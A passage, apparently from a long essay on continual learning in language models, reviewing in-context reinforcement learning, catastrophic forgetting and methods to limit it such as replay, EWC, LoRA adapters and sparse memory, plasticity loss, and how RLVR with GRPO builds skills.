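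The rule can't explain the result of a further test with ten slot machines. The machines that paid well were usually odd-numbered in training but even-numbered in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it had learned something more general about trying options and favouring those that pay. But choosing among ten machines is a very small problem.

Byrnes thinks researchers in this field confuse learning a task from a teacher with learning how to learn. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat the boss in a video game, you may beat it in two, because you have seen its weak point. He suggests ending the recordings well before the teacher reaches its best and checking whether the imitator keeps improving beyond that point. Laskin and colleagues started their transformer from histories from various stages of learning, and it improved on all of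 them until it was nearly optimal. But it had trained on complete histories, so its training data already included near-optimal play. One of Byrnes's readers trained a small recurrent network on 50-step histories of a slot-machine problem and reported that it kept learning until step 100. This is closer to the test Byrnes suggests, but it was informal and the task was again very simple.

Newer systems handle more varied tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) tested a model on 46 tasks it had not been trained on. With an expert's recorded demonstrations in its context, the model reached 102% of the expert's performance in a driving simulator, 78% and 92% in two simulators of energy use in buildings, and 100% on a set of control problems. These are strong results for learning from demonstrations, but they aren't evidence of a model discovering better strategies than those demonstrated.

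The method would also be hard to apply to deep skills. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that the method can require thousands of reinforcement learning runs, and that the ability to learn in context can fade as training continues. AlphaZero's 44 million chess training games make up only one learning history. If recording a game takes about 300 tokens, that history would be some 13 billion tokens long, and a thousand such histories would be nearly as long as Llama 3's training data.

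### Transformers that run Q-learning

The small linear-attention networks that learned to take gradient steps in context were fitting a straight line to examples. Two papers from 2026 extend the idea to learning from rewards. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, showed that a single attention layer can improve an agent's choices using two standard methods. Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, did the same with two layers for Q-learning, the method behind Byrnes's own example. Its update is:

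w_new = w + (α/n) Σᵢ φᵢ [rᵢ + γ maxₐ(w·φᵢₐ) − w·φᵢ]

Here φᵢ is a list of numbers describing the situation and the move at step i, and w is the list of numbers the agent is learning. Their product w·φᵢ is the agent's estimate of how much reward the move will lead to. The bracket compares that estimate with the reward received, rᵢ, plus the estimated value of the best next move, where φᵢₐ describes next move a. γ makes later rewards count for less, α sets the size of the update, and n is the number of steps.

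In the transformer, the first layer uses attention to compare the possible next moves, and the second computes the update. The output is a new w, which goes back into the prompt along with fresh experience. Because this loop can run as often as needed, the number of layers doesn't limit the number of updates. On small tasks that were not in its training data, the transformer did about as well as ordinary Q-learning.

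This disproves premise 4 if the premise is about what transformers could ever compute, but it is weaker evidence about what developers could train at a useful scale. The transformer's designers supply the descriptions φ, whereas a deep Q-network has to learn how to describe the screen. The design also needs 5d + 2 numbers per token to hold a w of length d, so at the width of Llama 3 70B, w could have about 1,600 entries. An early deep Q-network had roughly 700,000 weights.

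Training was also much easier than in Byrnes's example. Mo and colleagues gave the transformer the correct update to copy each time, while Byrnes's imitator is given only moves and would have to work out the updates behind them. Attention blends the values of the next moves instead of picking the highest, and lowering a setting called the temperature brings the blend closer to the true maximum. Even so, in the worst case the team analysed, halving the temperature required 32 times as many training steps.

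### Chain of thought, recurrence and tools

Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which is 80 in Llama 3 70B. In discussion with readers, Byrnes also argued that a person learning linear algebra needs far more steps than that, because each concept depends on earlier ones.

A model can get past this limit by writing out its intermediate steps. One reader suggested that it might learn new concepts this way, for example by working out what a matrix is and writing itself a good explanation. The keys and values stored for that explanation would then help the model process later tokens, much as updated weights would.

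Byrnes answered that the model's reasoning only adds more text to the textbook, and that at every token the model has to make sense of all of it "with fresh eyes" in one pass through its layers. He compared this to a woman who spends months studying linear algebra and then sends her notes back in time to her past self. The notes wouldn't help her past self much, because the important change was in her brain.

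The reader agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to look for better ones when those failed.

The cache keeps processed versions of earlier text, so the "fresh eyes" description is exaggerated. The upper layers can use what they computed about previous pages, although the lower layers can't. Models can also use new ideas of their own within a session, as GPT-6 Astra did with the compact notation it invented for ARC-AGI-3, but the games in that benchmark involve only a few new ideas. The linear algebra experiment would test whether a model could build up dozens of concepts, each depending on the one before.

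Writing also discards most of what the model has computed. One token from Llama 3's vocabulary carries about 17 bits, while the list of numbers the model computes it from has 8,192 entries. A recurrent model avoids this by passing a store of numbers, called its state, directly from one step to the next. Nesov estimates that current hardware could read an 85 GB state for every token for an extra $10 per million tokens. A state that size would be more than half as large as Llama 3 70B's weights, and he thinks it could hold any skill. Byrnes accepts that such a state could in principle do the job of another network's weights, but he doubts that training would ever find a good way to update it, or that it could run without an enormous loss of efficiency.

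Another reply is that notes and tools give the whole system unlimited room to change. A computer's processor stays the same but can run any program, and a model with unlimited notes could follow any procedure. Byrnes grants this, but says the model could do so without understanding what it was computing. It would also be very slow. If the procedure were training a network with 700,000 weights, writing them out at five tokens each would take 3.5 million tokens per update, or 3.5 trillion tokens for a million updates.

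A language model with access to a computer would do better to write and run a program that trains a second network, much as it could write a chess engine. The system could then gain a deep skill while the language model's weights stayed fixed, if the task allowed plenty of practice with reliable results. But the skill would come from updating the second network's weights, which is how Byrnes expects real continual learning to work.

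### Nesov's intermediate view

Nesov also expects in-context learning to fall well short of chess mastery, but because of how models are trained. In his view, fixed weights could in principle hold a learning procedure while a large recurrent state held the skills it produced, but developers don't yet have a way to train such a procedure well. Today's in-context learning comes from pretraining, he says. It needs far fewer examples than pretraining does but is worse at learning new concepts. Pretraining produces weaker skills than RLVR, so he thinks the skills in-context learning can produce are far weaker than those RLVR can.

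This fits the evidence better than the strongest form of Byrnes's claim. Researchers have trained small transformers specifically to learn from rewards, and fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on worked reasoning improved its ability to learn from documents. But Nesov may underrate what current training already does. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that as reinforcement learning tasks get longer, a model gains more from learning partway through an attempt, so training should increasingly reward that ability. This could partly explain the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3.

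### Room for years of experience

Amodei is more optimistic. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said in-context learning is like the way people learn on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. He said in-context learning and the broad knowledge models get from training might together be enough to produce his "country of geniuses", though he wasn't sure. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, and named longer contexts as one way to do it.

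A person might read or think about 40,000 tokens of language a day, close to Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour over a 16-hour day. That makes 1.2 million tokens a month and about 44 million in three years, enough to fill a million-token window 44 times. At Llama 3 70B's 320 KB per token, the cache for three years would take up about 14 TB. A single session would therefore need roughly the total memory of one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 systems. Newer models compress their caches, so they could need much less memory.

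Patel objected that people notice models getting worse as contexts grow. Amodei blamed training on short contexts and called this "an engineering and inference problem". He may be right about storage and speed, but Patel pointed out that training on longer contexts means fewer examples for the same amount of computation. A model would need many examples to learn how to use years of experience well.

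The two disagreed about what the model would gain from all that text. Patel asked when an AI could match a video editor who has spent six months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei suggested that it could study past interviews and edits, read what viewers had said and question the staff. He guessed, at roughly even odds, that an AI could match the editor in one to three years. Patel also argued that coding agents have an unusual advantage, because the code serves as a written memory that other jobs lack. Amodei thought this supported his view, since a new programmer might need six months to learn the code and a model can read it.

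Context windows already have plenty of room for chess games. At 300 tokens a game, a million-token window holds more than 3,000 games, and three years' worth of tokens would hold nearly 150,000. A strong player who studied 3,000 games closely would learn a great deal from them. To do the same, a model would have to use those games to get better at judging positions that appear in none of them, and a longer window doesn't provide that ability.

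## Fine-tuning on new experience, and forgetting

Gains in chess strength have so far come from new weights, so an obvious way for a model to learn during use is to fine-tune it on records of that use. This often damages older abilities. Researchers can now limit the damage when a model learns facts or fixed procedures, but they have much less evidence about harder skills.

### Why training on something new damages old abilities

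A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 1, so the input (1, 1) gives 2, which is the right answer for the first task. The second task is to give 3 for the input (1, 0), but the model gives 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. Because x₂ is zero, only w₁ changes, rising to 3. The model has now learned the second task, but for the first one it gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

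The model could have solved both tasks. Any two weights that add up to 2 solve the first, any pair with w₁ = 3 solves the second, and (3, −1) solves both. Gradient descent didn't find that solution because the training data no longer included the first task, so nothing lowered w₂.

A language model has far more room because it has billions of weights, but most of those weights take part in many tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in small networks in 1989, and it still affects large ones. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to turn requests into plans for using language and speech tools. After training, 77% of its plans for new requests were correct in every detail. They then began training it on a different family of tools. Within eight steps, it got none of the 408 test requests for the old tools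 right.

The model still partly had the old skill. When the researchers added the exact names of the required tools to each request, a model that had scored zero got 70% right. The original Qwen3-8B got none right with the same names, so the earlier training must have left something useful in the weights. The model had mainly lost the link from an ordinary request to the right procedure. With more training on the new tools, it began to lose the procedure too, and accuracy with the names supplied fell from 77% to 59% within the first 20 steps.

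Commercial training usually does less harm. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 cases in which developers had trained a model further, for example on code or mathematics. They counted the questions each model got right before the training and wrong afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. For example, if a model's score on four-option questions fell from 80% to 70%, about 2% of the questions would change from right to wrong through luck alone.

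Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less, although an earlier study had found the opposite. Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the model responded. For example, a model trained on code might answer a question about a president and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. These developers probably avoided worse forgetting because their training data was large and varied, while Qiu and colleagues switched abruptly from one narrow task to another. An assistant that learned from one employer's work would be closer to Qiu and colleagues' case.

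### Replaying old data

The simplest remedy, which dates from the 1990s, is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight model, suppose training alternates between the tasks and fully corrects each error. From (3, 1), training on the first task lowers both weights by 1, to (2, 0). Training on the second task then raises w₁ back to 3, giving (3, 0). The error on the first task has fallen from 2 to 1, and it halves again with each further round as the weights approach (3, −1).

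Replay works well in language models too. Qiu and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B five families of tools, one after another, with 1,000 training requests for each. Replaying only 100 old requests from each earlier family gave an average accuracy of 69% at the end.

The main drawback of rehearsal is that someone must keep the old data and train on it again. This is easy for five families of tools, but a large model's older abilities come from trillions of tokens, and a company that fine-tunes another developer's model usually doesn't have that data. The amount to rehearse also grows as the model learns more. Storing new experience that comes from customers also raises privacy problems.

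### Protecting important weights

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017 as a way to do without old data. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task for changing weights that mattered to the old one:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after training on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, based on the Fisher information, and is large if a small change in the weight would greatly alter the model's predictions on the old task.

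In the two-weight model, both weights have an importance of 1, because both inputs to the first task are 1. If the new loss is (w₁ − 3)² and λ is 2, the total loss is lowest at (2, 1). The model then outputs 3 on the first task, where the correct answer is 2, and 2 on the second, where the correct answer is 3. It has forgotten half as much as before, but also learned half as much. Changing λ can reduce the forgetting only by also reducing the learning.

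EWC misses (3, −1) because it treats each weight separately, while the first task depends only on the sum of the weights. A version that recorded the importance of every pair of weights would find that solution, but for a model with 8 billion weights the record would have 64 billion billion entries.

In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the EWC penalty made new tools harder to learn without preserving the model's skill with the old ones. The final model scored 0% on each of the first four tool families and 45% on the last, where several other methods scored over 70%.

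### LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter works by adding a correction to the model's tables of weights. If W is one of those tables, the corrected table is:

W_new = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is commonly made 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

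Limiting what training can change usually reduces forgetting, but it also reduces learning, as Dan Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024. Some forgetting remains because the adapter's correction applies to every input, including those unrelated to the new task. A developer can reverse the forgetting by removing the adapter, but that also removes the new skill.

One solution is to keep a separate adapter for each skill and choose between them. Qiu and colleagues trained one adapter for each family of tools and froze it. A simple classifier then picked an adapter based on the wording of the request and was right in 93% of cases. The table compares this method, Factorized Skill Memory, with others after all five stages.

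| Method | How it limits forgetting | First four families (average) | Last family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Keeps 100 old examples per family | 67.9% | 74.9% |
| Factorized Skill Memory | Chooses one frozen adapter per request | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Progressive-LoRA | Gives each family its own adapter | 51.7% | 53.0% |
| O-LoRA | Keeps each adapter's changes from overlapping earlier ones | 0% | 73.9% |
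| Learning without Forgetting | Trains the model to keep its old outputs | 0% | 73.9% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 0% | 44.9% |

The five adapters together added less than 1% to the size of the model. This method can therefore keep many separate procedures in little space, but it doesn't help the model combine them. Each request goes to a single adapter, and no request in the benchmark needed tools from two families. Experts usually have to combine what they have learned. A doctor who learns pharmacology after anatomy, for example, needs to use both on the same patient.

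The skills in this experiment were also shallow. An untrained Qwen3-8B given the correct tool names and argument fields scored 56% on average. Much of what the adapters learned was therefore probably which names to use and how to format the answer.

### Updating a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning is meant to store new knowledge in weights that other tasks rarely use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In one layer, they replaced the usual calculation with a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. A token's query selects the 32 slots with the best-matching keys and mixes their values, much as attention does with earlier tokens. The layer does this four times in parallel. Unlike the KV cache, the slots are weights, so what they store persists between sessions.

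Training only the slots that a new text reads would still cause forgetting, because some of them do general jobs such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot and train only those with the highest scores:

score = (c / C) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here c is the number of times the new batch of text reads the slot, and C is the batch's total number of reads. N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n is how many of them read the slot. If every ordinary batch reads it, the logarithm is zero and the slot stays frozen. If only one of 1,000 ordinary batches reads it, the slot gets a multiplier of about 6.

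The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using several rewordings of each and updating only 500 slots per step. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning, even though it had learned the new facts at least as well. These percentages exaggerate the practical difference, because a standard model that training had barely changed scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on those questions. The methods also used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. When the team used the same optimiser for all three, sparse updates still caused less forgetting, but by a smaller margin.

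Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, found a less favourable trade-off. They added memory slots to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, and trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions. They tested for forgetting with trivia questions and with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

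| Method | Medical questions correct | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Trivia questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Sparse memory caused almost no forgetting but gained less than half as much as full fine-tuning. The table shows its results with a new rule for choosing slots; with Lin and colleagues' rule, the same design gained only 0.2 points. Even full fine-tuning taught the model little, given that guessing among the four options would score 25%. The model gained five points from 60,000 questions, each used three times, which is far less efficient than how a medical student learns.

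The method also needs a model with memory slots. Lin and colleagues included them from the start of pretraining. Gupta and colleagues added them afterwards, which made the model about 10% larger and required extra training on 50,000 chat responses. Replacing existing layers with slots, instead of adding slots alongside them, did lasting damage to the model's other abilities. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, found that the best rule for choosing slots depended on the dataset.

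These experiments all taught mainly facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up is the natural solution today. They hope to extend the method to coding and reasoning, where it is harder to know what to retrieve, but they haven't shown that it works there. A fact can fit in a few dozen slots, but a skill such as judging chess positions may need changes to many calculations that other skills share.

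### Layers that learn at different speeds

In an ordinary transformer, the cache changes with every token and the weights stay frozen. *Nested Learning* (2025), by researchers at Google, adds memory that updates at rates between these extremes. Its "continuum memory system" is a chain of blocks that update their weights at different intervals, perhaps every few hundred tokens for one block and every few hundred thousand for another. Each block adds up the weight changes computed from its recent input and applies them together at the end of its interval. Fast blocks can learn something quickly but soon overwrite it, while slow blocks change less and can preserve useful information for longer.

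The researchers added these blocks to a Llama 3 model and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it forgot much of the Manchu when it learned Kalamang. Adding blocks reduced the forgetting, and with three speeds the model did nearly as well as when it had learned only one language.

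Learning to translate languages is closer to learning a rich skill than memorizing trivia is, but the sequence has only two languages, and models may translate Kalamang largely by matching example sentences. The design also needs extra computation to update weights during use, and a separate copy of the changing blocks for each user.

### New words instead of new weights

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, avoid forgetting by leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. To teach a new skill, they add new tokens to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent those tokens. A user then applies the skill by including its tokens in the prompt.

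The idea comes from words that already work this way. XOR is a logical operation that gives 1 when two bits differ. Several open models did better at XOR puzzles when the prompt contained the word "XOR" than when it explained the rule. The word "XNOR", for the opposite operation, is about 15 times rarer in print and gave no such benefit, presumably because the models had seen too few examples of its use.

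In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to do seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits or adding 1 to each digit. They then froze the model and taught it two new operations, with 20 tokens and 100,000 examples for each. One moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. The other replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1.

To check that the model had learned the new operation itself, the researchers left one of the old operations out of the training examples, then tested the model on combinations of the two. On average, the model got 72% of these combinations right for the digit-moving operation and 85% for the odd-and-even one. LoRA had learned the training combinations almost perfectly but did worst on the new ones. The two sets of tokens worked together without joint training, and did better than putting up to 100 examples of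 each operation in the prompt.

The team repeated this with Llama 3.2 3B, which learned to use two kinds of logical argument in short texts from 300 examples of each. When the prompt contained both sets of tokens, the model could usually include both arguments in one text.

The model keeps its old abilities because its weights never change, but for the same reason the tokens can only bring out calculations the model can already do. The odd-and-even operation is the exact reverse of one the model already knew. Adding more tokens didn't remove this limit, and beyond about 20 tokens the model became worse at combining the new operation with others. The experiments taught small, well-defined procedures, and the method seems unsuited to a skill that needs new calculations.

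### Reciting a text and reasoning with it

A model may also store new material but be able to retrieve it only in response to some questions. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as the composer of a fictional piece of music. If the training sentences began with the composer's name, the models couldn't answer when asked who composed the piece. A model with the same sentence in its context can easily answer the question.

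Lin and colleagues' memory slots suggest why this happens. The model can use a new fact to answer a question only if it reads at least one of the slots that training changed. One of their facts was that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The model read 169 of the same slots for the question and all the rewordings of the fact, and training 25 slots was enough for it to answer. If a question approached the fact from another direction, the model might read different slots and fail to find it. This is one reason to train on many rewordings of the same text.

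Models also benefit from practice at combining operations. In Berthon and colleagues' experiment, the model got 36% of new combinations right when its training examples used the odd-and-even operation only by itself, compared with 85% when the examples combined up to three operations. Similarly, fine-tuning on a textbook could teach a model to continue the book's sentences without teaching it to solve problems that combine material from two chapters.

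Developers can generate rewordings of a text, along with questions and worked problems. Methods such as Doc-to-LoRA and self-distillation try to use what the model understands when the text is in its context. For an established subject, a stronger model or a human expert can write good exercises. In Nesov's research project, nobody could yet write them reliably.

### Losing the ability to learn

Even a model that kept all its old knowledge might gradually become worse at learning, which is called loss of plasticity. One possible cause can be seen in a simple network where each unit outputs zero if its input is negative. If training changes a unit's weights so that its input is negative for all data, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent doesn't update them and the unit stops learning.

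Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for plasticity loss in transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away.

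All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. Models with 5 million and 12 million parameters got worse right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million got worse only after the seventh. Larger models also gained more at first from knowing other languages. The 314-million-parameter model's average loss while learning Vietnamese fell by more than 1.5% before it began to rise.

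Seven cycles are 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 for each of the 83 million parameters. That ratio is higher than for most models, but only about twice that of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The researchers also found that larger models last longer before losing plasticity, but a model ten times larger lasts less than ten times as long. Extending that trend to models thousands of times larger is very uncertain, but it suggests that loss of plasticity is a minor problem for an occasional round of fine-tuning and could matter for a model that trains continuously for years.

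Plasticity also declined when the researchers mixed the languages throughout training, so abrupt changes of task aren't the only cause. The decline was accompanied by inactive units, growing weights and attention heads that were no longer useful, but the researchers couldn't identify a single cause or find a fix.

### Has any method added several deep skills?

The strongest evidence that a model can learn more from weight updates than from stored text comes from *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026). The researchers gave models a stream of 200 grid puzzles based on 25 hidden rules. Each rule returned several times, after a gap and always with a new grid. A model could request examples of the rule or submit an answer, and was penalized for each example and each wrong answer. The researchers then froze the system and tested it on new grids for the 25 old rules and on 100 puzzles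 with unfamiliar rules.

One system updated a LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-9B as the stream went on. Qwen attempted the puzzles, a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, showed what it would have done in each situation Qwen reached, and the adapter learned to imitate it. Compared with the same model without learning, this system cut costs by 57% on the old rules and 29% on the new ones. Storing a program for each rule saved 65% on the old rules but only 3% on the new ones. Systems that kept notes also saved little or nothing on the new rules, even when GLM wrote the notes for Qwen.

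The trained Qwen solved about 50 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles, up from 18. Part of that gain came from learning to operate the agent software, because an untrained Qwen solved 31 with a simpler program. The rest suggests that the trained model had become better at this kind of puzzle in general. When the adapter learned from two streams at once, with a total of 50 rules, the saving on new rules rose to 40%, but learning 100 rules did not increase it further.

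This is an advantage of weights over notes, but it depended on a teacher that was already good at the puzzles. The researchers' attempts to train Qwen without one failed. People also don't need long practice to solve these puzzles, and the 25 rules are variations within one kind of task, so the experiment doesn't show a model learning several deep skills.

No published experiment on language models appears to show that. The closest results come from models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. At that size, replay and separate adapters preserved five families of tool procedures, and Lenton and colleagues' adapter improved at one kind of puzzle. The tests of sparse memory used models of 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters and mainly taught facts. The new vocabulary tokens added two small procedures at a time to models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

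Fine-tuning can improve a single difficult skill, as it did when researchers trained Qwen3-8B to play chess. Reinforcement learning has produced much stronger players, and some studies report that it causes less forgetting than imitation does. But even AlphaZero used a separately trained network for each of its three games. A proper test of continual learning would be to train one model to play chess well, then teach it an equally rich game that is new to it, and then a third. Researchers would measure whether the model could still play the earlier games and whether it learned each new one faster than the last.

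## Reinforcement learning as the present route to deep skills

Fine-tuning requires good examples, and for a new skill there may be nobody who can write them. Reinforcement learning can work without them if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, so a model can become better than anyone who might have taught it. However, it takes an enormous amount of practice, which developers can arrange for mathematics and programming but not for most other work.

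### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants a model to improve at competition mathematics and has thousands of problems with known answers. For each problem, RLVR goes through four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions (rollouts), with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
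3. The training program works out each rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. Gradient descent changes the weights so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The updated model then writes the next set of rollouts. A popular version of this method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is:

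Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

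Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a wrong turn that the model later corrected. The method works because, over many rollouts, useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures. To stop a lucky result from changing the model too much, the training program limits the credit for each token to:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, there is no further gain from making a good token more than 20% likelier in one round.

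Larger groups of rollouts give a more reliable comparison but take longer to produce. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared groups of 8, 16 and 32 in *Ring-Zero*. The model improved most per update with 32 rollouts and most per hour with 8, so they chose 16 as a compromise.

### Why it takes so much practice

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k rollouts is:

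1 − (1 − p)^k

Each pass or fail also carries at most 1 bit of information on average. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is highest when the model succeeds half the time.

| Chance of success per rollout | At least one success in 8 | In 64 | In 1,000 | Bits per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 |
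| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | nearly 100% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 63% | 0.011 |

In the last row, a thousand rollouts provide about 11 bits in total. If each rollout is 20,000 tokens long, the model has to write 20 million tokens to get those 11 bits, which is less information than it takes to specify one token from Llama 3's vocabulary. A worked solution contains far more information, although much of it may have little to do with the skill.

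Long tasks make the problem worse, because the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the "Multiplicative Barrier". A model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time will complete the task about once in 1,250 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed about once in eight attempts. The paper argues that RLVR makes previously unsolvable problems solvable in this way.

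### Who sets the exercises?

Language models learn some deep skills from pretraining, so Nesov's claim that RLVR is currently the only way they learn them is too strong. Models become fluent in Portuguese this way, which takes a person years, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct probably got its skill at chess from text too. The claim is more convincing for skills that ordinary text doesn't demonstrate well enough or often enough. In competition mathematics, for example, reinforcement learning has taken models no larger than DeepSeek-V3 to gold-medal standard. Nesov also claims that nobody has automated RLVR for new skills.

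To teach a new skill with RLVR, someone has to choose tasks of suitable difficulty, build an environment where the model can attempt them, and write a program or marking scheme to judge the results. Developers buy much of this expert work from companies such as Mercor and Surge.

Nesov's estimate of available computing power suggests that it could support far more training tasks than experts could write. He assumes that a gigawatt of computing costs $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months, and that a large model can write a million tokens for $10. Three months would therefore produce 300 trillion tokens. A task with 16 rollouts of 20,000 tokens uses about 300,000 tokens, so three months of computing would cover a billion tasks at about $3 each. An expert who wrote ten tasks every working day would need about 400,000 years to write that many.

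Developers can automate part of this work. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the model must use the answer to the first to solve the second. After training on pairs, models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters did better on chains of three. The 8-billion-parameter model got 74% right, compared with 46% after ordinary RLVR. In another system, Absolute Zero, the model proposes its own practice tasks and learns from solving them.

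These methods still need original problems with known answers, or a setting where a program can check any answer. They produce more exercises in a subject where developers already know how to mark answers. Nesov expects developers to automate much more of the work while they train new models, but thinks it would be far harder for a model to set up its own training after release. No result from 2026 seems to show a model setting up its own training for an unfamiliar profession.

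### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR gives a model abilities it didn't have. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the original model solves a problem once in 200 attempts and the trained model solves it nearly every time, training has made an existing ability more reliable. The ability may be new if the original model never solves the problem.

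Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 questions that it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

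However, the total can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can hardly improve its pass@256 score, but it can make the model less varied and so less likely to solve other problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth pass, its single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

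After reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number that the original had. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's score on difficult benchmarks. With no successes to reinforce, that training could only make failed answers less likely, which made other answers more likely.

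Longer training has also produced gains. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that long runs kept increasing the number of problems models could solve in some difficult areas of coding but levelled off in others. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training with an all-or-nothing reward failed on programming tasks that the model never solved at the start. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before returning to the stricter reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. The model then suddenly found the key strategy and soon solved nearly all the tasks.

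Tang and colleagues saw both effects in a trillion-parameter model. Its pass@1024 score (the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts) rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt score kept rising. They think reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) first uncovers abilities left unused after pretraining and then makes them reliable, but can't supply mathematical concepts missing from the pretraining data.

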